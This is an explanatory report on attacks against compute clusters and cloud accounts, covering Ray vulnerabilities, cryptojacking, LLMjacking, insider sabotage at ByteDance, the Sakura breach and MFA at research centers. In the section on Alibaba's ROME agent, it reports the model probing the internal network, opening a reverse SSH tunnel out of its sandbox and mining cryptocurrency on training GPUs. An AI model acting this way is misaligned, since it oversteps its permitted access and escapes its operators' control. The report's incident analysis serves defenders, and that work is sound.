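From version 2.61, every Ray cluster requires a login unless the operator disables it, according to the documentation for Ray's own developers. A head node without a token will not start. If the operator turns the login off, Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. This default protects clusters whose operators never chose a setting, but only after they upgrade. The Next Web describes Ray clusters as the kind of system that data-science teams set up quickly and then forget, so many of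 the most exposed clusters may be among the last to get the new version.

The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it unencrypted in the user's home directory. Ray also sends it over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. An intruder who copies the token can use it until someone restarts the cluster with a new one and distributes that to every machine and user. SSH keys without a passphrase pose a similar problem, except that everyone on a Ray cluster has the same token. Ray's documentation still tells operators to keep clusters on a controlled network and to treat the login as an additional protection, as Anyscale had argued in 2023.

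### CVE-2025-62593 and the developer's browser

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that let attackers reach clusters that were not open to the internet. A developer running Ray on her own machine could be attacked just by visiting a malicious website or seeing a malicious advertisement, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025).

Browsers normally stop a website from controlling other programs on a visitor's machine. The attack got around this with DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address a website's name points to, so that the browser treats the developer's own Ray dashboard as part of the site. To prevent such attacks, Ray rejected requests labeled as coming from a browser. In Firefox and Safari, however, the website could change that label and then submit a job, which the developer's machine would run.

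This is a problem for Anyscale's argument that the network should protect Ray. The developer may have had a good firewall, but her browser was already behind it. A login would have stopped a website that didn't have the token, and Anyscale first turned the login on by default for local clusters.

On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, confirming that attackers were using it. Federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using the software. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, gives the flaw's severity as 9.4. CISA published no victims, dates or details of the attacks and listed use by ransomware groups as unknown, so it isn't clear whether anyone had used the browser method successfully on a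 large scale.

Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, a study by the security company Bitsight, records a much earlier attempt on 24 November 2025, two days before the flaw was officially published. A demonstration of the attack was already public. The botnet's operators sent requests directly to honeypots on the internet, without going through anyone's browser, but mistakenly labelled them as coming from one, so Ray's original check would have rejected them. Godinho found it confusing that the operators followed new flaws so closely but made such mistakes. His honeypots show that people were trying to use the flaw, but not that they had broken into any real cluster by then.

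An agency that upgraded to Ray 2.52.0 by 20 August closed the route through the browser. But if its cluster was open to the internet with the login turned off, anyone could still submit a job to it, as in both ShadowRay campaigns.

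## How do attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts?

An intruder with a stolen cloud key can order new machines at the owner's expense, whereas the intruders on Ray clusters took over machines the owners had already set up. Attacks that Microsoft described in 2023 ran up more than $300,000 in charges. In a campaign that Amazon described in late 2025, miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder getting in.

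The intruder doesn't exploit a flaw in the provider's systems. The requests are the same ones a paying customer would send.

### Keys left in public

Developers sometimes write a cloud access key into a program or settings file and then accidentally publish it. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) describes a test of 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 10 August 2026, 88% of them still worked, and 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. The median age of the working keys was about five years. Few owners had replaced their keys. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13.7% of the users Truffle could check had a newer one. Truffle released a tool for analyzing leaked keys on the same day, so it had a commercial interest in the findings, but its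 main result is hard to exaggerate because testing whether a key works gives a yes-or-no answer.

Thieves search for these keys too. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, exposed keys on GitHub and saw a mining operation use them within five minutes. AWS had automatically quarantined the keys, which limited what the miners could do, so the researchers had to lift the quarantine to see the rest of the operation.

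A quarantined key still works for some requests. According to Techzine, AWS had already flagged 929 of the keys in Truffle's study, some more than three years earlier, and anyone holding one could still log in. Constantin (2026) noted in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* that the quarantine leaves an intruder with plenty of options. AWS presumably hesitates to cancel a key outright because the customer's own programs may depend on it.

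Malware can also collect credentials from machines, as TeamTNT's self-spreading worm did in 2020. CERT-EU's *A cryptomining worm that steals AWS credentials* (2020) explains that AWS credentials were easy to steal because users' machines stored them unencrypted. The worm sent the credentials to TeamTNT and installed a Monero miner. It also looked for unprotected installations of Docker, a system for packaging and running programs. CERT-EU couldn't tell whether the worm reused the stolen credentials automatically or a person chose the next victim. Records from mining pools showed at least 119 affected systems, a small number for a worm.

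In nearly all the cases that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, the hijacked account had no multifactor authentication. The responders found no sign of password guessing, so they thought leaked credentials were probably the most common way attackers got in.

### Have software flaws overtaken stolen keys?

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* suggests that credentials have become less important to attackers. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins at Google Cloud customers in the first half of 2025, but only 27.2% in the second half. Flaws in software that the customers had installed accounted for 44.5% in the second half, the first time they had exceeded credentials since Google Cloud began publishing these reports in 2021.

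Google attributes 2.9% of first-half incidents to software flaws. It gives the same 2.9% for a narrower group, flaws that let an outsider run code, so it may have counted the two halves differently. Even so, the other causes it lists for the first half leave at most 11.7% for software flaws of every kind, so the share still rose a lot. The samples are probably small. Google gives no counts, but its percentages could come from as few as 34 incidents in the first half and 81 in the second.

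The same report includes contrasting figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which traced 83% of its cloud cases in the second half of 2025 to stolen or misused identities and only 2% to software flaws. These figures are weak evidence of how miners get in. Mandiant's cases include other providers' clouds and online office software, and 73% of them involved attempts to steal data. Companies are more likely to hire outside investigators for a data theft than for a miner on a forgotten server, which they can delete.

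The same difference makes it hard to tell whether mining has become less common. In September 2022 Google reported mining in 65% of compromised cloud accounts, according to Open Source Watch. Those accounts and Mandiant's 2025 cases are too different to compare.

Software flaws suit miners who don't care whose machine they get. In late 2025, attackers installed the mining program XMRig about 48 hours after the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software. But an intruder who gets in this way can usually use only the machines that already exist, while one with a key to the whole cloud account can order more. BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* describes the same limit in TeamTNT's attacks on exposed Docker servers, where the group could install only as many miners as the machines would hold.

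### Ten minutes from entry to mining

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes one such intruder's actions, almost request by request, in a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The intruder had credentials with nearly full administrative privileges and connected from an outside hosting company.

The intruder first checked each account's quota, the provider's limit on how much a customer can run at once. The intruder then sent several requests to start machines, marked as trials. For a trial request, AWS checks the permissions without starting anything. Trial requests are free and easy to overlook. AWS advises customers who never use them to treat any that appear as an early warning.

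In this campaign the intruder used the existing quotas. Microsoft found that other intruders had quotas raised first, up to a month before starting any machines. This is risky because Microsoft reviews the increases and some require a support ticket, but it gives the intruders access to GPUs. By Microsoft's figures from February 2023, an Nvidia A100 could make 175 million guesses a second at the puzzle of one Ethereum offshoot, seven times as many as the older T4. An unexpected quota increase is one of the first things Microsoft's responders look for, and it can warn the account's owner several weeks before the large charges begin.

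The intruder on AWS then ordered computing from two services. One runs packaged programs without the customer managing a server. The intruder created dozens of clusters on it, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack, and requested ten copies of the miner at a time, each with 16 virtual processors. If 50 clusters each ran ten copies, the account owner would be paying for 8,000 virtual processors.

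The other service rents whole machines. The intruder set up 14 groups, each set to start with 20 machines and able to grow to 999. Few accounts have a quota near the maximum of almost 14,000 machines, but requesting that many ensured that only the quota limited the theft. Some groups used the spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount. AWS has separate quotas for spare and regular capacity, so the intruder could get more machines by ordering both.

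Microsoft saw one intruder use several hijacked subscriptions to start GPU machines in one region after another over three hours. A region is a geographical area in which the provider groups its data centers. The user accounts had never created a machine before, and the organization had never used GPUs in those regions. Automation made the deployment fast, but it also produced a regular pattern that stood out from the way employees ordered machines.

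Some intruders had to install GPU drivers on the new machines before they could mine, and they did this in bulk with Microsoft's own add-ons. The mining software then connected to a mining pool. Such a connection from a company's server is strong evidence of a compromise, but by the time it appears, the account owner is already paying for the machines.

These are the traces an owner could find at each step. CloudTrail is AWS's log of requests, and GuardDuty is its monitoring service. Phrases in quotation marks are alert names.

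| Step | Trace on AWS | Trace on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a stolen credential | GuardDuty's "AnomalousBehavior"; a quarantine policy on a key that AWS knows has leaked | A high risk score for the login |
| Check of limits and permissions | Quota queries and trial requests in CloudTrail | A run of failed orders because the quota is too low |
| Higher quota | None reported in this campaign | "VM quota modified after risky user signed in" |
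| New machines | GuardDuty's "CompromisedInstanceGroup", which combines several signs | "Mass provisioning of GPU virtual machines for possible cryptocurrency mining" |
| Mining | GuardDuty's "BitcoinTool.B", for contact with mining addresses | "Digital currency mining activity"; sudden installation of GPU drivers |
| Slower removal | Requests in CloudTrail that turn on protection against deletion | "Suspicious subscription transfer to external tenant was detected" |

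### How Amazon noticed

AWS's security engineers discovered the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. Only AWS could have made that comparison, because each customer could see only its own account. A single customer might have attributed the unusual activity to a colleague's script.

GuardDuty had flagged the stolen credentials because someone was using them from an unusual network to make requests that were unusual for those accounts. It also flagged the mining addresses. A feature AWS had recently launched then combined these signs into one critical alert.

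AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but doesn't say whether the alerts came within the ten minutes the miners needed. It also doesn't say how many victims there were or how much they were billed. The package that contained the miner was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but one victim could account for hundreds of those downloads, since starting another copy of the miner can mean downloading the package again. The article is also an advertisement for GuardDuty, which customers have to turn on. To get the combined alert for the service that runs packaged programs, they also have to turn on more detailed monitoring.

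### Steps that slow removal

AWS lets customers protect a machine from accidental deletion. The intruder turned this protection on for every machine, so anyone who wanted to delete the miners had to turn it off first. A person who knows about the protection can do that easily, but an automatic tool that only orders the deletion will fail, and the miners will keep running until somebody finds out why.

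After setting up the miners, the intruder created a small program that anyone on the internet could start without logging in. The intruder also created a new user with its own key and full access to AWS's email service, apparently to send phishing messages from the victim's account. Deleting the miners and canceling the stolen key would not have removed this user. Sharma and Krous had described the same problem at research centers in 2011, where attackers added their own SSH keys to victims' accounts.

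Some of the intruders Microsoft investigated transferred the victim's subscription, which holds the rented machines, to an organization they controlled or to another victim's organization. Part of the log moves with the subscription, but Microsoft's cloud records later changes to access rights in the new organization, where the victim's staff may not be able to see them. Investigators have to reconstruct the sequence of events from both organizations' records.

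### Charles Parks and the school without students

From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, opened numerous accounts at two well-known cloud providers rather than stealing anyone's key. He used various names and companies, such as MultiMillionaire LLC, and mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero on the machines without paying the providers.

He persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. He told one that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but he had no such company and no students, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

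The providers noticed his questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, but when they asked him about them, he put them off. If he had hijacked a real company's account, the company could have told the providers that something was wrong. Because he was the account holder himself, they had no other customer to ask.

Federal agents arrested him on 13 April 2024. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), the office's first release on the case, lists the charges as wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. In December he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carried up to 20 years in prison, as the office announced in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. A judge in Brooklyn sentenced him in August 2025 to a year and a day. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he had bought with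 the proceeds. The judge postponed setting the amount of restitution.

### What the victim pays for each dollar mined

Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in coins. Open Source Watch and BetaNews both reported a similar calculation by the security company Sysdig for a set of TeamTNT's attacks. The same comparison can be made for the NSF-funded researcher who mined bitcoin with his own account.

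| Case | Value of the computing | Value of the coins when mined | Cost per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | More than $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | About $3.50 |
| NSF-funded researcher | More than $150,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 | $15 to $19 |
| TeamTNT, a set of attacks | More than $430,000 | More than $8,100 | $53 |

A paying customer would have lost money in all three cases, and Microsoft says the same of mining on rented processors or GPUs in general. A thief doesn't pay for the computing, so the mining only has to earn enough to justify what the theft requires, which may be a few days of programming and perhaps buying a stolen password. Parks boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a script and then "didn't work the rest of the year."

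A fall in coin prices therefore gives cloud customers only limited protection. If Monero lost half its value, TeamTNT would still make a profit, and its victims would pay about $106 for each dollar it mined. Thieves would stop only when the coins were no longer worth the effort, which automation keeps small.

The ratios differ partly because of what the thieves mined and when. Coin prices were high in early 2021, and miners could still earn Ether with GPUs. TeamTNT mined Monero on whatever machines it could reach. The computing is also valued at what a customer would pay, which includes the provider's profit. The providers that Parks cheated probably lost less than $3.5 million, since some machines might otherwise have been idle. A customer whose account is hijacked loses the full price if the provider insists on payment.

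### Is a billing alarm enough?

At the South African center that runs Lengau, users noticed the miners because their own jobs slowed down. A cloud customer may not get that clue, because the miners run on new machines and don't slow the customer's own programs. But the customer may notice if the intruder uses up the account's quota and the business can't start a machine it needs.

The account owner can set a budget alert, which sends a message when charges pass a chosen amount. Only 262 of the 2,754 accounts that Truffle examined (9.5%) had one. Truffle recommends setting an alert, even at $10.

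An alert like this goes off only after some money has been spent, but it can still prevent most of the charges. In 2024, Oligo put the price of Amazon's most expensive GPU machines at about $98 an hour. At that rate, twenty of them would cost about $47,000 a day and take more than six days to reach $300,000. An owner who got the alert after a full day and shut the machines down at once would avoid more than 80% of that bill.

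Security monitoring can alert staff earlier than a budget alert, at the first strange login or request for a higher quota, before the intruder has spent anything. But somebody has to turn it on for every account and region, read the alerts, and decide whether an unusual order came from an intruder or from a colleague with a new project. A budget alert doesn't depend on recognizing the intruder's method, because a miner with an innocent name and an encrypted connection costs as much to run as any other.

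For a small account that nobody watches, a budget alert is probably more useful than monitoring, because it takes a few minutes to set up and a $10 limit will catch almost any mining. A large company needs monitoring more. If its normal bill is a million dollars a month, the limit has to be higher than that, and an intruder who starts early in the month could mine for days or weeks before the alert goes off.

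### Who bears the bill

AWS says the 2025 campaign took place "in the customer domain of the shared responsibility model." Under this model, the provider protects its data centers and services, and customers protect their own keys and settings. A customer whose key is stolen therefore initially owes for whatever the thief ordered. Microsoft also counts the $300,000 as a cost to the attacked organizations. Neither company says how often it reduces or waives such bills.

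In the Parks case, the providers had no honest customer to charge, so they took the loss themselves and had a direct financial reason to catch him. When a hijacked customer pays in full, the provider has sold its computing at the normal price, and its reasons to stop the theft are to protect its reputation and keep the customer.

### Selling access to AI models

A stolen cloud key can now be worth more for its access to large language models (LLMs) than for mining. Sysdig calls this kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, "the new cryptomining" and dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on Mandiant's work for victims, reports that some incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. In several cases, the intruders had switched on AI services that the victim had never used, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*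 (Sugue, 2026) reports. Tredger (2026) reports in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* that one reseller offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. It left one company with almost $1 million in charges, and the reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to earn that much. Budget alerts that arrive a day late are much less useful when charges grow this quickly, so Mandiant and Google also recommend spending caps and limits on each model.

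Intruders still mine cryptocurrency, and some also steal keys to AI services. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in on a server running LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI providers and stores the keys for them. The intruders stole the keys, removed other intruders' mining software and prepared the server to run their own.

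## What is known of attacks on clusters that train AI models?

Very little is public about outsiders breaking into the clusters where AI companies train their models. Apart from the exposed Ray clusters, the two best-documented cases began inside the affected companies. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, an intern interfered with colleagues' training jobs in 2024. At Alibaba, a model in training opened a connection to an outside machine and used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud provider that rents out GPUs, disclosed a serious breach in August 2026 but has not confirmed any effect on its GPU service.

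None of the documented cases includes a confirmed theft of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training, from a training cluster.

### Training jobs that kept failing at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media said a trainee had planted malicious code in ByteDance's training system. According to Fortune (2024), some posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and others said he had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless." ByteDance then confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. According to TechNode (2024), the company said that claims about 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, and that its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. It had dismissed the intern in August.

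ByteDance said in a notice to all staff on 5 November that the intern had attacked a research project's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. Later that month a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit against him. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode. Company insiders told the Chinese news site ifeng that ByteDance sued because he kept denying the attacks, blamed another intern and complained to the police about rumors.

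The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg interpreted the ruling as also taking away all his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The intern says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may be part of the sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

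That month the intern, who had since founded an AI company, gave his account on a podcast. Former colleagues responded with a long document. The two accounts differ mainly in how long the interference lasted and how well he hid it.

| Version | Period | What he did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intern | About ten days | Stopped or stalled one colleague's jobs by hand, about five times | Disrupted that colleague's experiments |
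| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs | Wasted resources, but no harm to commercial projects |
| Former colleagues | March to 30 July 2024 | Made hidden changes to the training code of two projects | Months of failed runs and debugging |

According to the colleagues, the intern first disrupted LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. When ByteDance moved more GPUs to a video project called Goku, he began disrupting that. From May to July, the Goku team repeatedly reran jobs and moved them between machines to find out what was wrong. A large training run can fail because of a bad GPU, bad data, a poorly chosen setting or a coding mistake, and a fault that comes and goes is especially hard to trace. If a run worked after a change, the team couldn't tell whether the change had fixed the problem. The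 colleagues say the intern took part in the team's discussions about the failures.

The team found the cause by chance on 30 July, when a member investigating another failure noticed strange changes on one machine to the code that feeds data into training. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day the team found many programs in the intern's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports the colleagues' claim that these programs imitated unreliable hardware and disguised the time a file was altered. The intern says he lost access to the company's systems soon after he was discovered, according to DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026).

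Three people signed the colleagues' document, and ifeng found that their GitHub profiles fit the roles they claimed. That check supports their identities more than their technical claims, and they aren't neutral, since they are the alleged victims. But ByteDance's own allegation, made two years earlier, already covered June and July, which is hard to reconcile with ten days. The intern had not responded to the new details when the articles appeared.

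The intern told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers. Stopping a job frees its GPUs, but a job that hangs or trains badly keeps them busy, so this motive doesn't easily explain the stalled jobs that both he and his colleagues described.

The ByteDance intern had a valid account, as did the researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded machines. The researcher left an unusual foreign connection that staff could notice, but the main symptom at ByteDance was a failed training run, and training runs often fail without an attack.

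### The model that mined cryptocurrency

Alibaba researchers describe a stranger incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training the AI agent ROME. ROME is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and programs. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that leads to success. The model ran its code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

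Alibaba Cloud's firewall service reported a burst of security violations from a team's AI training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The charts the team used to monitor training had shown no sign of the problem.

The team first suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the model was running code. The logs from those episodes showed that the model had issued the commands.

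In one episode, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an address outside Alibaba. Such a tunnel, like a reverse shell, lets an outside machine in over a connection started from inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The model also used GPUs assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders on exposed Ray clusters had done much the same, so the team could not tell from network traffic alone whether a person or the model was responsible.

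The task instructions did not call for a tunnel or for mining, and the tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The term suggests that they somehow helped the model with its tasks, but it's hard to see how mining would help it pass a programming test. The model may instead have picked up the idea from its training material. The team built the tasks partly from more than 20,000 public code repositories and from commands posted on developer forums, which could include mining programs. The logs show that the model issued the commands but don't show why it did.

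The account also leaves out the incident's date, the number of GPUs involved, the cost, and who controlled the outside address, so nobody outside Alibaba can judge whether the mining was a brief attempt or caused a substantial loss. All the evidence comes from Alibaba's team, though the team had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own sandbox.

In response, the researchers collected the unsafe actions from all their logs and sorted them by type. They then built ordinary-looking tasks that tempted the model to act unsafely, such as a programming job it could finish faster by changing protected system files. They also added examples of safe solutions to the training data. This may make ROME less likely to misbehave, but it doesn't limit what the model can access if it does. The firewall detected the problem because it worked independently of the model.

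### Sakura Internet and its GPU customers

Sakura Internet detected a problem in its servers on 9 August 2026. In its first notice, eight days later, the company reported that someone had logged in to 583 customer accounts on its rental server service, which hosts websites and email. The intruder had reached the accounts through Sakura's management environment and left malware on some servers. As at Fugaku, this route bypassed users' logins, so strong passwords gave no protection.

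On 19 August, the company announced that someone might also have accessed its sales management system. Sakura Internet (2026) reported in *当社システムへの不正アクセスに関するお知らせ* that 1,360,563 member records might have been affected. The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, the services each customer had bought and the amounts billed. Sakura said it had not confirmed that any data had left its systems.

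A third notice followed on 10 September, at the end of the investigation. By then the number of rental server accounts had risen to 951. The sales system had been accessed between April 2023 and March 2026, as Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet finds access to 1.36 mln accounts in cyberattack investigation* also reports. Sakura discovered this more than three years after it began, and only because it was investigating something else. It found no clear evidence linking the two intrusions.

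*What Sakura Internet's Breach Disclosure Teaches Us* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Sakura's first notice listed its GPU service, Koukaryoku PHY, among the services on which the company had confirmed no impact. That wording does not rule out an impact that Sakura had not found. The notice came out two days before the company disclosed the breach of its sales system. Hamamoto works for a company that sells security training, but his account separates the published facts from his advice.

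According to the second notice, the sales system was separate from the systems that run services such as Sakura Cloud, which is some reassurance for GPU customers. But the separation wasn't complete, because the sales system held initial passwords for some rental servers and virtual machines in readable form, according to Hamamoto. Customers who had changed their passwords were not at risk from this. He mentions no such passwords for GPU machines.

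Even without access to the GPUs, an intruder could have learned from the records what each customer had rented, for how long and at what price, which could help someone choose a target. Sakura has not said how many of the affected customers used Koukaryoku PHY. The breach of Fugaku also exposed the registration data of people who used RIKEN's AI machine Rikyu.

Sakura did not disclose how the intruder got in, who was responsible or whether a software flaw played a part. It said it was withholding technical details so that others could not copy the attack. Suspicious activity on the rental servers seemed to go back to July 2025, but the logs were too limited for Sakura to confirm that it belonged to the same intrusion.

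### Has anyone stolen model weights?

The clearest proven theft from an AI developer was of documents. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes them as documents on AI chips that he wanted for a startup in China. Intruders on the exposed Ray clusters could have copied models, but Oligo did not show that any had.

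Perhaps nobody has stolen weights from a training cluster. Criminals usually want money for what they steal, as the seller of the alleged Tianjin files did, and to sell it they have to tell somebody what they have. A developer could also easily recognize its own model if it circulated widely. If criminals often stole weights, at least one case would probably have become public by now. They may also have little reason to try, since anyone can download capable open models for free and computing time is easier to turn into cash.

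This argument doesn't apply to a competitor or an intelligence service that wants to use a model quietly. Copying leaves the original in place, and the transfer can be inconspicuous. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. At the speed the Tianjin seller's story implies, a thief could copy it in less than an hour. Spread over six months, the same theft would require only about 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly one megabit per second, which is less than many video calls use. A company can restrict outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights, but training clusters also legitimately send large files to storage.

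The known cases make it plausible that a company could overlook such a theft. For years, Sakura failed to notice the access to its sales system. ByteDance's engineers say they searched for months for the cause of failures that disrupted their work every week, and a thief who only read files would cause no disruption to alert them.

The lack of a confirmed case is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals rarely steal weights for money. It is very weak evidence against a few careful thefts by a state or a competitor. A company might also have discovered a theft and not disclosed it.

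### Who has to tell the public?

In Japan, public institutes and private companies report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Hamamoto explains that a preliminary report is due within roughly three to five days. A final report is due within 30 days, or 60 if someone may have caused the leak for an improper purpose. The organization also has to notify the people affected. RIKEN reported the Fugaku breach about three days after confirming it. A company that stores its customers' data with a provider such as Sakura may have to file its own report if an intruder breaks into the provider.

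These rules protect people whose personal data is exposed, so they might not apply if an intruder copied model weights but no personal data. Newer AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, require some developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, but the regulator doesn't have to publish what it learns.

Sakura Internet had other reasons to disclose the unauthorized access. Telecommunications companies in Japan must report leaks of private communications to the government. The company is also listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where it published its *Notice Regarding Unauthorized Access to the Company's Systems* (2026) and told investors it was still assessing the financial effect. A privately held AI company has no public shareholders to inform.

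Public centers answer to more people. RIKEN had to explain itself to the education ministry, a South African minister had to answer a question in Parliament about Lengau, and the NSF's inspector general reports to Congress. In most cases the public learned promptly that something had happened, but this oversight does not guarantee a full explanation. RIKEN has not published the settings that let the intruder in, and Edinburgh never named the flaw on ARCHER.

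| Case | Operator | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | Public institute | Email to users, then a public report | 2 to 3 days after confirmation |
| Lengau | Public center | Emails to users, then news reports | Days |
| Sakura Internet | Listed company | The company's own notice | 8 days after detection |
| ByteDance | Private company | Social media posts | About 11 weeks after discovery |
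| ROME | Alibaba research team | A technical paper | Unknown |

Legal duties explain only part of the difference. When a public supercomputer closes, its thousands of outside users want to know why. If an AI company shuts down a training cluster, the people who notice are mostly its own employees, who usually have to keep its business confidential. ByteDance's team knew about the sabotage at the end of July 2024, but the company didn't confirm it until October, after the story had spread online.

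## What did operators change after the breaches, and did it help?

After the break-ins of 2020, European computing centers mainly changed how people log in. Many now ask for a code from a phone as well as a key or password, and a few have begun replacing permanent SSH keys with certificates that expire within a day. Some also limit the addresses users can connect from, or have moved administrators onto separate networks. There seems to be no public count of break-ins at computing centers for 2025 or 2026 that would show whether these changes worked. Most of the evidence comes from examining older cases to see which step of an intrusion a measure would have stopped.

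### A second proof of identity

MFA makes it harder for an intruder to get from one center to the next. Someone who has copied a researcher's key at one center can't use it at another without her second proof of identity, usually a six-digit code that an app on her phone regenerates every 30 seconds.

American centers adopted MFA first. Berkeley Lab was moving its users to one-time passwords before 2011, and by 2020 MFA was common at US centers, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Two weeks after ARCHER closed, the 28 people at that meeting, mostly British research software engineers, discussed whether MFA was "an overkill response" that might hold up research. The argument for MFA was that it would limit an intruder's movement between systems, since many researchers had accounts on several.

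ARCHER at first chose a weaker protection than one-time codes. When it reopened, users needed a key with a passphrase and a password, and Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that they could not reuse old credentials. Queen Mary University of London says it made the same change to its cluster in response to the 2020 attacks. Two credentials are better than one, but an intruder who controls a user's computer can copy the key file and record the passphrase and password as the user types them. A recorded one-time code stops working within a minute or so. ARCHER's successor replaced the password with such a code on 6 December 2023, about three and a half years after the break-in (ARCHER2, 2023).

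The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) closed two machines in May 2020 and had introduced codes by August. The Swiss center CSCS was explaining its new multi-factor authentication (MFA) to users by December 2022 (CSCS 2022) and now requires it for all its services and systems. LRZ, near Munich, requires a second factor for SSH logins (LRZ, *Two-factor Authentication*). Finland's CSC extended MFA to the web interfaces of two supercomputers in April 2025 (CSC 2025). Web interfaces need MFA too, because someone with a stolen password could otherwise use them to avoid the SSH login.

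Guo and colleagues call MFA "a proven method" in NIST's 2024 guide but cite no measurements. In the best-documented test, at Berkeley Lab in 2010, an intruder got past one-time passwords by hijacking a user's open session, but this required having root on her machine while she was connected. MFA for users would not have kept out the Fugaku intruder, who bypassed the user login. It could protect other centers from the stolen keys, which is why Kyoto University turned it on.

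### Programs that can't type a code

Many researchers use programs that log in automatically, perhaps hundreds of times, to submit jobs and collect results. These programs may run overnight, when nobody is there to enter a code.

When KIT reopened its machines in mid-June 2020, it no longer let users log in with SSH keys. KIT (2020) acknowledged "severe restrictions" for researchers, whose automated programs could no longer connect. Two months later it allowed keys again, in two forms. An interactive key lets the user run any command but requires them to enter a code, at most once an hour. A command key needs no code, but it works for only one command and staff have to approve it.

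A thief who steals a command key for copying data might copy the files that the command can reach. But the key doesn't open a command line, so the thief can't use it to attack the operating system and become root unless the permitted command has a flaw. Command keys seem a good compromise, though they give staff more requests to review.

Centers differ in how often they ask for a code. At RWTH Aachen (2023), users who log in with a key have to enter a code only every 10 hours. That is much more convenient than KIT's hourly limit, but a thief with a copy of the key may also be able to log in without a code during those 10 hours.

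The British engineers also discussed sending several connections through a single SSH session, so that the user enters a code only for the first. This also helps an intruder who already controls the user's machine. Sharma and Krous had listed reusing an existing session among the possible ways around one-time passwords. Another option, which NERSC offers, is to run the automation on a machine inside the center. The program then doesn't have to log in from outside, and its key doesn't need to be stored on a university computer.

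These systems also depend on the login nodes accepting only approved keys. In January 2026, the operators of NEMO, the Freiburg cluster that was the site of the first known break-in of the 2020 attacks, discovered that its login nodes were also accepting keys stored in users' home directories. NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration. Sharma and Krous had seen attackers leave their own keys in home directories, so the mistake had reopened a well-known way for intruders to regain access.

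### Certificates that expire within a day

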